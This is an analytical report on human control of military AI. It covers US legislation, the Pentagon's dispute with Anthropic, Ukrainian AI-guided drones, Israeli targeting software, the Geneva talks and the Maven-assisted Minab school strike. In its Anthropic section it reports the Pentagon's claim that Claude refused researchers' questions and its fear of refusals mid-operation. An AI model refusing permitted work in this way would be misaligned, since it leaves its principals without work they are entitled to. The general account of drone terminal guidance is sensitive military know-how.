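The Senate Armed Services Committee responded in its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would write the human-judgment rule into law and require that people be able to supervise autonomous systems and to intervene or shut them down. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

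Read literally, these conditions are stricter than the directive. A launch-and-leave weapon like Israel's Harpy might not meet the intervention requirement. The records requirement might also rule out an opaque targeting model, unless a log of its inputs and scores counts as "logic". Both outcomes would depend on the final wording and any exemptions. NOTUS points out that the bill, like the directive, does not specify what human judgment must involve.

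The Arms Control Association reports that the same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and would set up a robotics command much like Hegseth's. The committee's members seem to want autonomous weapons with tighter safeguards. They would also have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential skills in the armed forces, which is a sensible question after the experience of the Patriot crews.

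The committee wants the Pentagon's testing office to check that these systems work against an enemy that adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this is law. On 22 July the House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212, which would require the Pentagon to update its directive taking many of the same issues into account, but would leave it more discretion. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig. Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

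If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January, both bills expire. Ernst is leaving the Senate, but Jack Reed, the Democrat in line to lead the Armed Services Committee, co-wrote the bill on which the Senate provisions are based. The restrictions could return next year with a stronger sponsor.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The armed forces were already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks when, in the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon sought to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

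The talks collapsed, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, four days after publicly announcing that he would. The designation allowed the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The government normally reserves the label for companies with links to foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon's case rests on reliability and control. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation. This resembles the refusal prediction, although here, unexpectedly, civilian leaders rejected an AI system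 because they could not be sure what it would do in combat.

Another argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic. A company that can forbid one use of its product could later forbid others, but elected governments, not suppliers, normally decide how a country fights. Slotkin made much the same point, despite her concern about safeguards.

Anthropic's supporters reply that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Seventeen former national security officials, from both Republican and Democratic administrations, backed Anthropic's appeal in October. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards. They also argued that developers will stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

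The two sides don't quite agree on what Anthropic forbids. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost and a weak source, reports that Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the dispute covers a lot of software that leaves people in charge. But his claim is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's use of Claude to support operations against Iran, which continued after the talks failed.

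Hegseth relied on a supply-chain provision in Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| | Title 10 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
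| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Free speech | Hegseth retaliated against the company for speaking out | Hegseth acted because contract talks had failed |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the second ruling, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. For the judges to uphold the designation, it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

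Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has overturned rulings that had favoured the executive. News coverage up to early December reported no decision.

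This dispute is the best evidence that American political leaders will use coercion to keep fully autonomous weapons possible. They accepted a long court fight to avoid a contract that forbade such weapons. But keeping the option open does not mean they will use it, and the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Hegseth may have cared mostly about the principle that no supplier should have a veto.

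The resistance also came from a company, not from officers, and Hegseth dealt with it by relying on other suppliers. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the Pentagon still used models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and Michael said it had not been hard to give up Claude. One company's refusal therefore does little to limit what the department can do while other companies are willing to sell.

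Some suppliers may push the other way. Michael's Project Meridian, which studies what future wars will look like, includes Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril. Their companies sell AI or autonomous systems to the armed forces, so both men have a financial interest in more autonomy. Their membership doesn't prove that they have changed any policy.

### How much has changed in practice?

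At a Wall Street Journal conference in November, Michael said the armed forces were still quite conservative about using AI to fight wars and relied more on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation to develop targets, according to the newspaper's paraphrase. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said. He also insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level".

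His account deserves some weight, since he wants more military AI and has little obvious reason to understate what the department has already done. But he was speaking after an American strike had hit an Iranian girls' school, and he declined to discuss it. An AI targeting system had been involved in planning that strike, so an official who expects questions about it has a reason to play down the software's role. His description is also hard to reconcile with another official's claim that computer vision and Claude had raised the number of targets processed to 5,000 a day. Both statements could be true if people still investigated the targets that commanders chose to strike.

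Michael made much bolder claims about drones. He said the United States had made about 1,000 under the previous administration and now had a stockpile of about 500,000. Production and stockpile figures are not directly comparable, but these suggest that the number of drones grew enormously under the current administration. By his account, people still did most of the work of choosing targets.

The October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covered ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in real operations. A careful developer should find such risks, and most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI.

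Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are not a department instruction. Officials said they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines. The division that helps to teach them had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of those posts, and the GAO expected the Pentagon to leave the rest empty. Three people cannot give much help to more than 300 AI projects. Under those conditions, human control can weaken without anyone ordering its removal, because project teams may field a system before anyone has worked out how its users should supervise it.

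## Do Ukraine, Israel and China follow the same pattern?

In the United States, civilian leaders are the loudest advocates of military AI. In Ukraine, the demand for automation came instead from drone units, because jamming kept cutting them off from their drones. In Israel, intelligence officers built the AI targeting tools, and there is no public sign that ministers had to press them. China's leader has called for AI-enabled warfare, but Chinese military specialists have written that the technology isn't ready.

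### How jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone

A first-person-view drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot steers it with radio commands. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies, so the receivers can no longer pick out the signals.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers for the center's March 2025 report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Large stations with powerful generators disrupt signals over wide areas. Small portable jammers protect a tank or a gun within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone in the last seconds of the attack, when it most needs steering. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's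 own jammers often interfere with its drones.

Automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight deals with this by moving the steering onto the drone:

1. The pilot flies to the area and finds a target on the video.
2. The pilot confirms the target and flips a switch, and the software draws a box around it.
3. A small computer on the drone follows the boxed object from one camera image to the next and steers towards it.
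4. If the link fails, the drone continues its attack. If the link holds, some systems let the pilot make small corrections.

The guidance covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module with a camera and computer for $50 to $100. Because a person has chosen the target, a drone used this way counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

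A New York Times report from December 2025, copied in the AI Incident Database, describes an attack on a warehouse in Borysivka that piloted drones had failed to hit. The crew sent a Bumblebee, a quadcopter made by a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. After it lost its signal on the way down, it kept adjusting its course and hit an outside wall. Nobody knew whether it had hurt any Russian soldiers, but the crew expected them to leave.

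Both armies also counter jamming without automation, using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. The pilot keeps control until impact. That units adopted both automated and cable drones suggests they wanted drones that reached their targets, and cared less about whether a person or a computer steered them.

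### How often guided drones hit, and how many there are

The jump in drones' success rate that Steckler cites comes from Bondar's interviews. Other published figures look similar, but none comes from a controlled comparison. The Christian Science Monitor repeats what a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024, and DroneXL (2026) repeats a claim from the Bumblebee's sales pamphlet.

| Who gave the figure | Hits when flown by hand | Hits with automatic guidance |
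|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |
| CSIS's interviewees, published in 2025 | 10–20%, and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
| Bumblebee's maker | Not given | Over 70% |

People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told Bondar that the 70–80 percent figure was right, but the companies sell the guidance. A strike also counts as a success if the drone hits within a "reasonable radius", even if it misses the weak point of a tank. Guidance might make a novice hit several times as often, but only roughly double the hit rate of a highly skilled pilot. Even so, the military value could be large. Bondar reports that units often need one or two guided drones for a target that used to take eight or nine.

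Few drones used AI at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was yet fielding AI drones in large numbers, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

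That had changed by the summer of 2026. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that short-range drones got AI guidance on a large scale from 2025. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front followed in 2026. Ukraine's interceptor drones had also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025, Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June.

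Drones with automatic guidance may still be a minority. Drones under full human control were "far more abundant" at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds, according to New York Times reporting reposted as *Ukranian Drones*. The defence ministry has since claimed that drones struck more than a million verified targets between January and mid-July 2026 (Hodunova (2026), in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). That total covers every kind of drone, so it doesn't show how many strikes relied on automatic guidance.

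### What Ukrainian units still leave to people

Bondar found that Ukrainian forces would automate almost anything that helped them fight, except the decision to attack. Operators could override the automatic functions, and the long-term plan still limited people's role to that decision. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it's unclear how far the rules extend.

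An expert interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) gives a practical reason for keeping the operator, which is that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and attack friendly troops or civilians. Soldiers in other countries express the same worry in surveys.

But the expert also describes a drone that does more than guide itself over the last stretch. After an operator brings it to an area and contact fails, it searches for a target and identifies it by itself. A person has still selected the target if the operator told the drone to find one particular launcher, but if it may attack any truck on a road, the drone selects the target and is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. A unit could move from the first use to the second through a software update and a change in habits, and video of the strike might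 look the same. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

One person, the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, says Ukraine has already tried a fully autonomous attack. He described the 2024 test in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to UNITED24 Media's account of the interview, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no video or control link and with orders to attack whatever they found. Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and reportedly found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.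 If it happened, some Ukrainians were willing to try a fully autonomous attack in 2024, but there is no evidence that such attacks became routine.

Drone makers want to go further. The Fourth Law's plan ends with sentry drones that wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and take off by themselves to ram incoming drones. Front-line soldiers might accept these more easily than drones that hunt for people because, like the Phalanx gun on a warship, they would protect their users from a fast attack at close range.

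### Who asked for automation in Ukraine?

Ukraine's experience suggests that soldiers do not generally refuse opaque systems. Neural networks now steer some Ukrainian units' drones. Bondar calls such models a "black box" and thinks full autonomy will stay risky until operators can understand how the models decide. Yet she found broad agreement among commanders that machines should replace people in direct combat, although nobody had written this down as a strategy. They were short of soldiers, their crews were tired, and Russia had many more men.

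The pressure from soldiers and volunteers was more specific. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025, arrived excited and left "a bit disillusioned", partly because jamming defeated so many drones. Volunteer groups worked on adding AI to drones, and companies adjusted their software after new pilots complained. AI guidance also spares crews much of the training that armies struggle to provide, since soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day.

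Politicians were also pushing for autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former digital minister who became defence minister in early 2026, offered partners millions of labelled combat images in March so that they could train AI for autonomous systems. "The future of war is autonomy," he said (Antena 3, *Războiul viitorului*, 2026). His ministry launched an AI centre the same month. After resigning in July, he called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

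It is hard to say whether the push came first from soldiers or politicians, because Fedorov had promoted military technology for years before he ran the defence ministry. But there is little evidence that a minister forced guidance systems on unwilling crews. The Ukrainian case therefore contradicts the simple claim that front-line users reject systems they can't understand. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because most of these crews still pick the target and their drones are expendable.

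### Who built Israel's targeting tools?

Israel's best-known military AI tools are decision-support systems, which recommend targets but do not fire at them. Gospel suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military says that Lavender is only a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

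According to the public record, these tools originated with military officers. The Israeli military created a targets directorate in 2019, under its then chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, to find targets faster. Kochavi said in a 2023 interview that intelligence staff used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the directorate's AI system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. He presented this as an achievement of the armed forces.

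Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals-intelligence agency Unit 8200 in 2021, had argued for such a system in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published that year under his initials. He complained of a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. Sariel was a serving intelligence officer when he made this argument, which comes very close to asking for fewer people in the decision itself.

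Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the army authorised wide use of the Lavender software after the war in Gaza began. The defence ministry also encouraged military AI. Its director general, the former general Eyal Zamir, said in 2023 that he wanted Israel to become an AI "superpower", and the ministry set up an administration for AI and autonomy in January 2025. By then, intelligence units had been using AI to find targets for several years.

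So officers appear to have started the work on these tools, and politicians appear to have approved or at least not opposed it. But journalists' sources were mostly intelligence personnel, who would know more about their own commanders than about private talks between ministers and generals. Ministers also decided to wage the war that created the large demand for targets.

Some of the resistance also came from intelligence officers. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior military figures had argued for years about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the emphasis on technology had weakened older analytical skills. The officers were not in danger if the software made a mistake. How carefully Israeli staff checked the software's suggestions is a separate question from who introduced it.

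### China's ambitions and doubts

Chinese leaders expect AI to change how wars are fought. The 2019 defence white paper described a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese armed forces' term for fighting in which AI plays a central part. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China should develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster.

Xi is both the party's leader and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, so it is hard to separate political leaders from officers as one can in the United States. Chinese military theorists had been writing about intelligentised warfare for years before his speech. He may have been pushing the armed forces or endorsing what their own thinkers already wanted.

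The best evidence of doubt is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022 and found defence specialists worried about nearly every stage of building and using military AI. They wrote that the armed forces lacked good data and that sensors, networks and testing were inadequate. They also questioned whether commanders could trust systems that might fail in unfamiliar conditions or that an enemy could deceive.

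American and Ukrainian users express much the same doubts. But the Chinese doubts come from specialists writing for other specialists, so they don't show what a submarine crew or drone operator in China would accept. An author who lists obstacles may be asking for research money to remove them, and military censors decide what appears in print. The articles are also several years old, and AI has improved a great deal since 2022.

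Newer material shows continued interest but little about use. In *Robot Dogs and AI Drone Swarms* (2025), Reuters examined research papers, patents and procurement notices, and found that Chinese military institutions were seeking AI for target recognition and battlefield decisions. Some wanted to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Patents and procurement notices show what an institution hoped to build or buy, but not whether a unit received the system or what its crew were allowed to delegate to it.

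The Chinese Communist Party's demand for control could make autonomous weapons either more or less attractive. The armed forces belong to the party, and political commissars and party committees share authority with commanders. Autonomous weapons could appeal to leaders who doubt their soldiers' loyalty, but a weapon that selected its own targets would attack without approval from any commissar or committee. Software that sends more information to headquarters may therefore suit the party better than a weapon that selects targets on its own at the front. This is an inference from how the party organises its forces, and no published Chinese order settles the matter.

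China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no combat record like Ukraine's or Israel's to compare with official statements. They can't tell from unmanned vehicles in a parade whether a person or a machine would select the targets. China might already have given machines more of the decision than the United States has, or much less, and outsiders can't rule out either from public sources.

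### What governments wanted in Geneva

The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The conference chair had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, but some governments rejected the word "negotiate", according to reports by Reuters and other outlets that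 the newsletter Banner and Backbone compared in *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*.

Russia obstructed the talks most openly. On the first day it objected to the presence of observers, which moved much of the week's discussion behind closed doors, and it later demanded changes to unrelated passages. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments can update voluntary rules faster, and that a treaty would create different rules for countries that joined and countries that didn't. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a compromise.

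| Government | Position in Geneva | What is known of its forces' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blocked a mandate to negotiate | Developing AI drones and using some in Ukraine |
| United States | Wanted a non-binding instrument | Uses AI to help find targets, and has had automatic defensive weapons for decades |
| Israel | Opposed the push for early binding rules | Uses AI to recommend targets, and has had the Harpy drone since the 1990s |
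| China | Supported a new protocol or was open to one | Investing heavily, but outsiders can verify little |
| Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or was open to one | Uses automatic guidance widely, and reportedly tested a fully autonomous attack |

The positions of China and Ukraine come from the Guardian, relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026). Israel's comes from Reuters, relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), which counted around 100 countries in favour of binding rules. Press accounts disagree about France and Germany. The Guardian listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as military powers that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR listed them among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules. France also sought support for a mix of binding and voluntary measures.

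Some of these positions are hard to judge because the talks require consensus. A government that privately disliked a treaty could let Russia block it and take the blame, without opposing it openly. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent", according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* (2026).

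Support for a treaty doesn't necessarily mean restraint either, because much depends on what the treaty would forbid. In a 2018 working paper, China called a weapon unacceptable only if it was impossible to switch off and could learn beyond what people expected. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would hardly limit China. Ukraine can support a protocol while its companies work towards full autonomy, because no text yet defines the limit.

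Opposition to a treaty is equally poor evidence that a government has removed people from its decisions, since the government may only want to keep that option. Changes to particular clauses are more revealing. In September, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the experts' draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). The edit leaves both governments free to drop such checks, though neither has announced that it will.

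## Can human control be lost without anyone deciding to remove it?

Human control can weaken as a side effect of other decisions, such as buying software or planning a faster campaign. A person still approves every target, as the rules require, but gradually stops catching mistakes. The predictions that soldiers will refuse automation and that ministers will impose it both miss this possibility, because they assume that somebody makes a choice about automation.

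Human control is especially likely to be lost this way with decision-support systems. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover stand-alone software, and a strike that a person approves counts as a human decision, however briefly they looked at the recommendation.

### How approval becomes routine

Control could weaken in five steps:

1. An armed force installs software that finds possible targets faster than its analysts can.
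2. It keeps the same number of reviewers, because trained people are scarce or because it bought the software to save on staff.
3. The list of targets grows, so reviewers have less time for each one.
4. Most recommendations turn out to be right, and people who rarely find a mistake stop looking hard for one.
5. The records still show that a person approved each strike, so on paper nothing has changed.

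The third step follows arithmetically from the first two. Those two are less certain, since a commander could hire more reviewers or limit the target list. The West Point cadets rarely accepted wrong advice, but they had answered before they saw it, so their result may not apply to someone working through a target list, who sees the machine's answer first.

In an invented example, 20 reviewers work 12 hours each, or 14,400 minutes in total. Five percent of the targets the software picks are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 percent of these errors when they have time and 20 percent when they are rushed.

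| | 1,000 targets | 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 14.4 minutes | 1.44 minutes |
| Wrong targets on the list | 50 | 500 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong targets they approve | 20 | 400 |

Rushing doubles the reviewers' error rate, from 20 wrong approvals per 1,000 targets to 40. The list is also ten times longer, which multiplies the number of errors by another ten. Even if the reviewers stayed as careful as before, they would approve 200 wrong targets out of 10,000.

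The force would need 200 reviewers to keep spending 14.4 minutes on each target. If it kept only 20 reviewers, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent to bring approved mistakes back down to 20. The catch rates are guesses, and the actual effect of haste could be much smaller or larger.

### Maven and the cell of 20 people

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the Pentagon's main targeting software works. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects a target, compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for each weapon that could reach it, and orders the attack from the same screen. All US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

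Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for the research centre CSET, gives the best-known figure for Maven's efficiency. She reported that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, needed roughly 20 people to match the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

The figure is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. Probasco drew on unattributed interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise. She left out details of the system because it was still in use, and she gave no error rate with the comparison. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so no civilians were at risk. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but it compares numbers of staff.

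Armed forces can use fewer people in targeting without losing judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If so, an analyst who took an hour over a target spent less than two minutes weighing the evidence. Software that gathered the data could cut that hour to ten minutes and still leave more time for thought. Cukor has an interest in making this case, and his percentages are rough, but his argument is the best reason to doubt that faster targeting is always more careless.

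Whether analysts get that extra time depends on how their commanders use the time saved. Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 made all of them, each decision would get 72 seconds, though Probasco doesn't say how many people would share the work. Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, a weak source for this, gives one targeting officer's estimate that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it. On that estimate, the software cut his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

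In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this is ten times as many as was possible before Maven. It also claims that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, because users can validate the AI's labels. But its article gives no figures for how long users spent checking the labels or how many errors they caught.

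### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives a breakdown that adds up to 156: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker. Of the pupils killed, 73 were boys, although some reports call it a girls' school. Other reports give higher totals. A UN communication in July cited at least 168 deaths but did not present this as a final count.

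The fullest account of what went wrong is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Staff fed the old entry into Maven along with other possible targets, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

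The officials said that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

No published evidence suggests that AI ordered the Minab school strike. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision, but that is his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

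Several parts of the case fit the mechanism. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. With Maven, much of the preparation of target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. But that figure covers only the preparation of lists, and nobody has published how many people reviewed the school or how long they spent on it. A human made the original error, and a slower review using the same database might also have missed it.

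Hegseth had also weakened one of the checks by cutting the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. These decisions about speed and staffing could reduce human control without anyone proposing to hand it to a machine.

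The inquiry began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. Senior Pentagon officials then planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report was still unpublished on 27 November, when ABC Color reported that Washington had not yet acknowledged responsibility. Cooper, however, had linked the damage to an American attack before the House in May. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

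In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The House's draft defence act would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the Armed Services Committee. Until the report is released, most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Many articles repeat their account without independently confirming it.

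### Did Israeli staff spend 20 seconds per target?

In Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation of Israel's Lavender software, sources said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, the 20 reviewers in the invented example could approve 43,200 targets in one 12-hour shift.

The Israeli military rejected this account of its procedures and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the military described what its rules require and Abraham's sources described what people did.

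Kahn and colleagues conclude in a footnote that the reports that staff had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's 2024 reporting for the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may attack. On this account, commanders had decided how confident they needed to be that somebody was a legitimate target.

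A footnote doesn't settle the dispute, but it points to a separate problem, which is that a commander can keep control and use it badly. In another invented case, software scores suspects from 0 to 100, and a commander lowers the minimum score for an attack from 90 to 70. The list grows from 1,000 names to 3,000. Analysts spend half an hour on each name and correctly confirm that it meets the new minimum. More civilians will probably die, although nobody has rushed and no analyst has deferred to the machine. Giving the analysts more time would do little good unless the commander also raised the minimum.

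Both explanations could be partly right. A permissive rule leaves reviewers little to check, so their reviews are naturally short. To separate the two effects, an investigator would need records of how long reviews took and how strong the evidence was for each approved target. Neither side has published such records.

### Could software improve the checking?

The Minab case is also an argument for more automation. A reviewer with 14 minutes might never find a colleague's note in a system he doesn't normally open. Software could search both databases, compare the entry with recent satellite images and warn him about the soccer pitch. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. The tools have already caught some anomalies, according to one unnamed person familiar with the work.

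In the first invented example, suppose a checking tool catches 70 percent of the 50 wrong targets. Rushed reviewers who catch a fifth of the remaining 15 would let 12 through, fewer than the 20 that careful reviewers let through without the tool. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, only 15 would get through.

An armed force could therefore make fewer mistakes while its people exercised less control. Someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths might accept that, but someone who thinks a person must make a real decision before anyone is killed would not.

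The calculation assumes that the checking tool doesn't make the same mistakes as the targeting software. If both had relied on the database entry for Minab, both would have approved the school as a target. The calculation also assumes that the number of targets stays at 1,000, but a commander who trusts the new tool might lengthen the list.

People may also take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is valid. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which someone follows a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some Centcom staff made an error of omission by expecting Maven to warn them about old intelligence. A tool that does warn about civilian sites makes that error more tempting, because the absence of a warning will usually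 mean that the target is valid.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to the people who connect a system's developers with its users. These integrators must make sure users understand what the software shows and what it leaves out. The article concerns decisions to go to war, but its point also applies to targeting. Palantir didn't consider it Maven's job to find flaws in the intelligence, but some users thought it was, and apparently nobody corrected them in time.

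### What an armed force could measure

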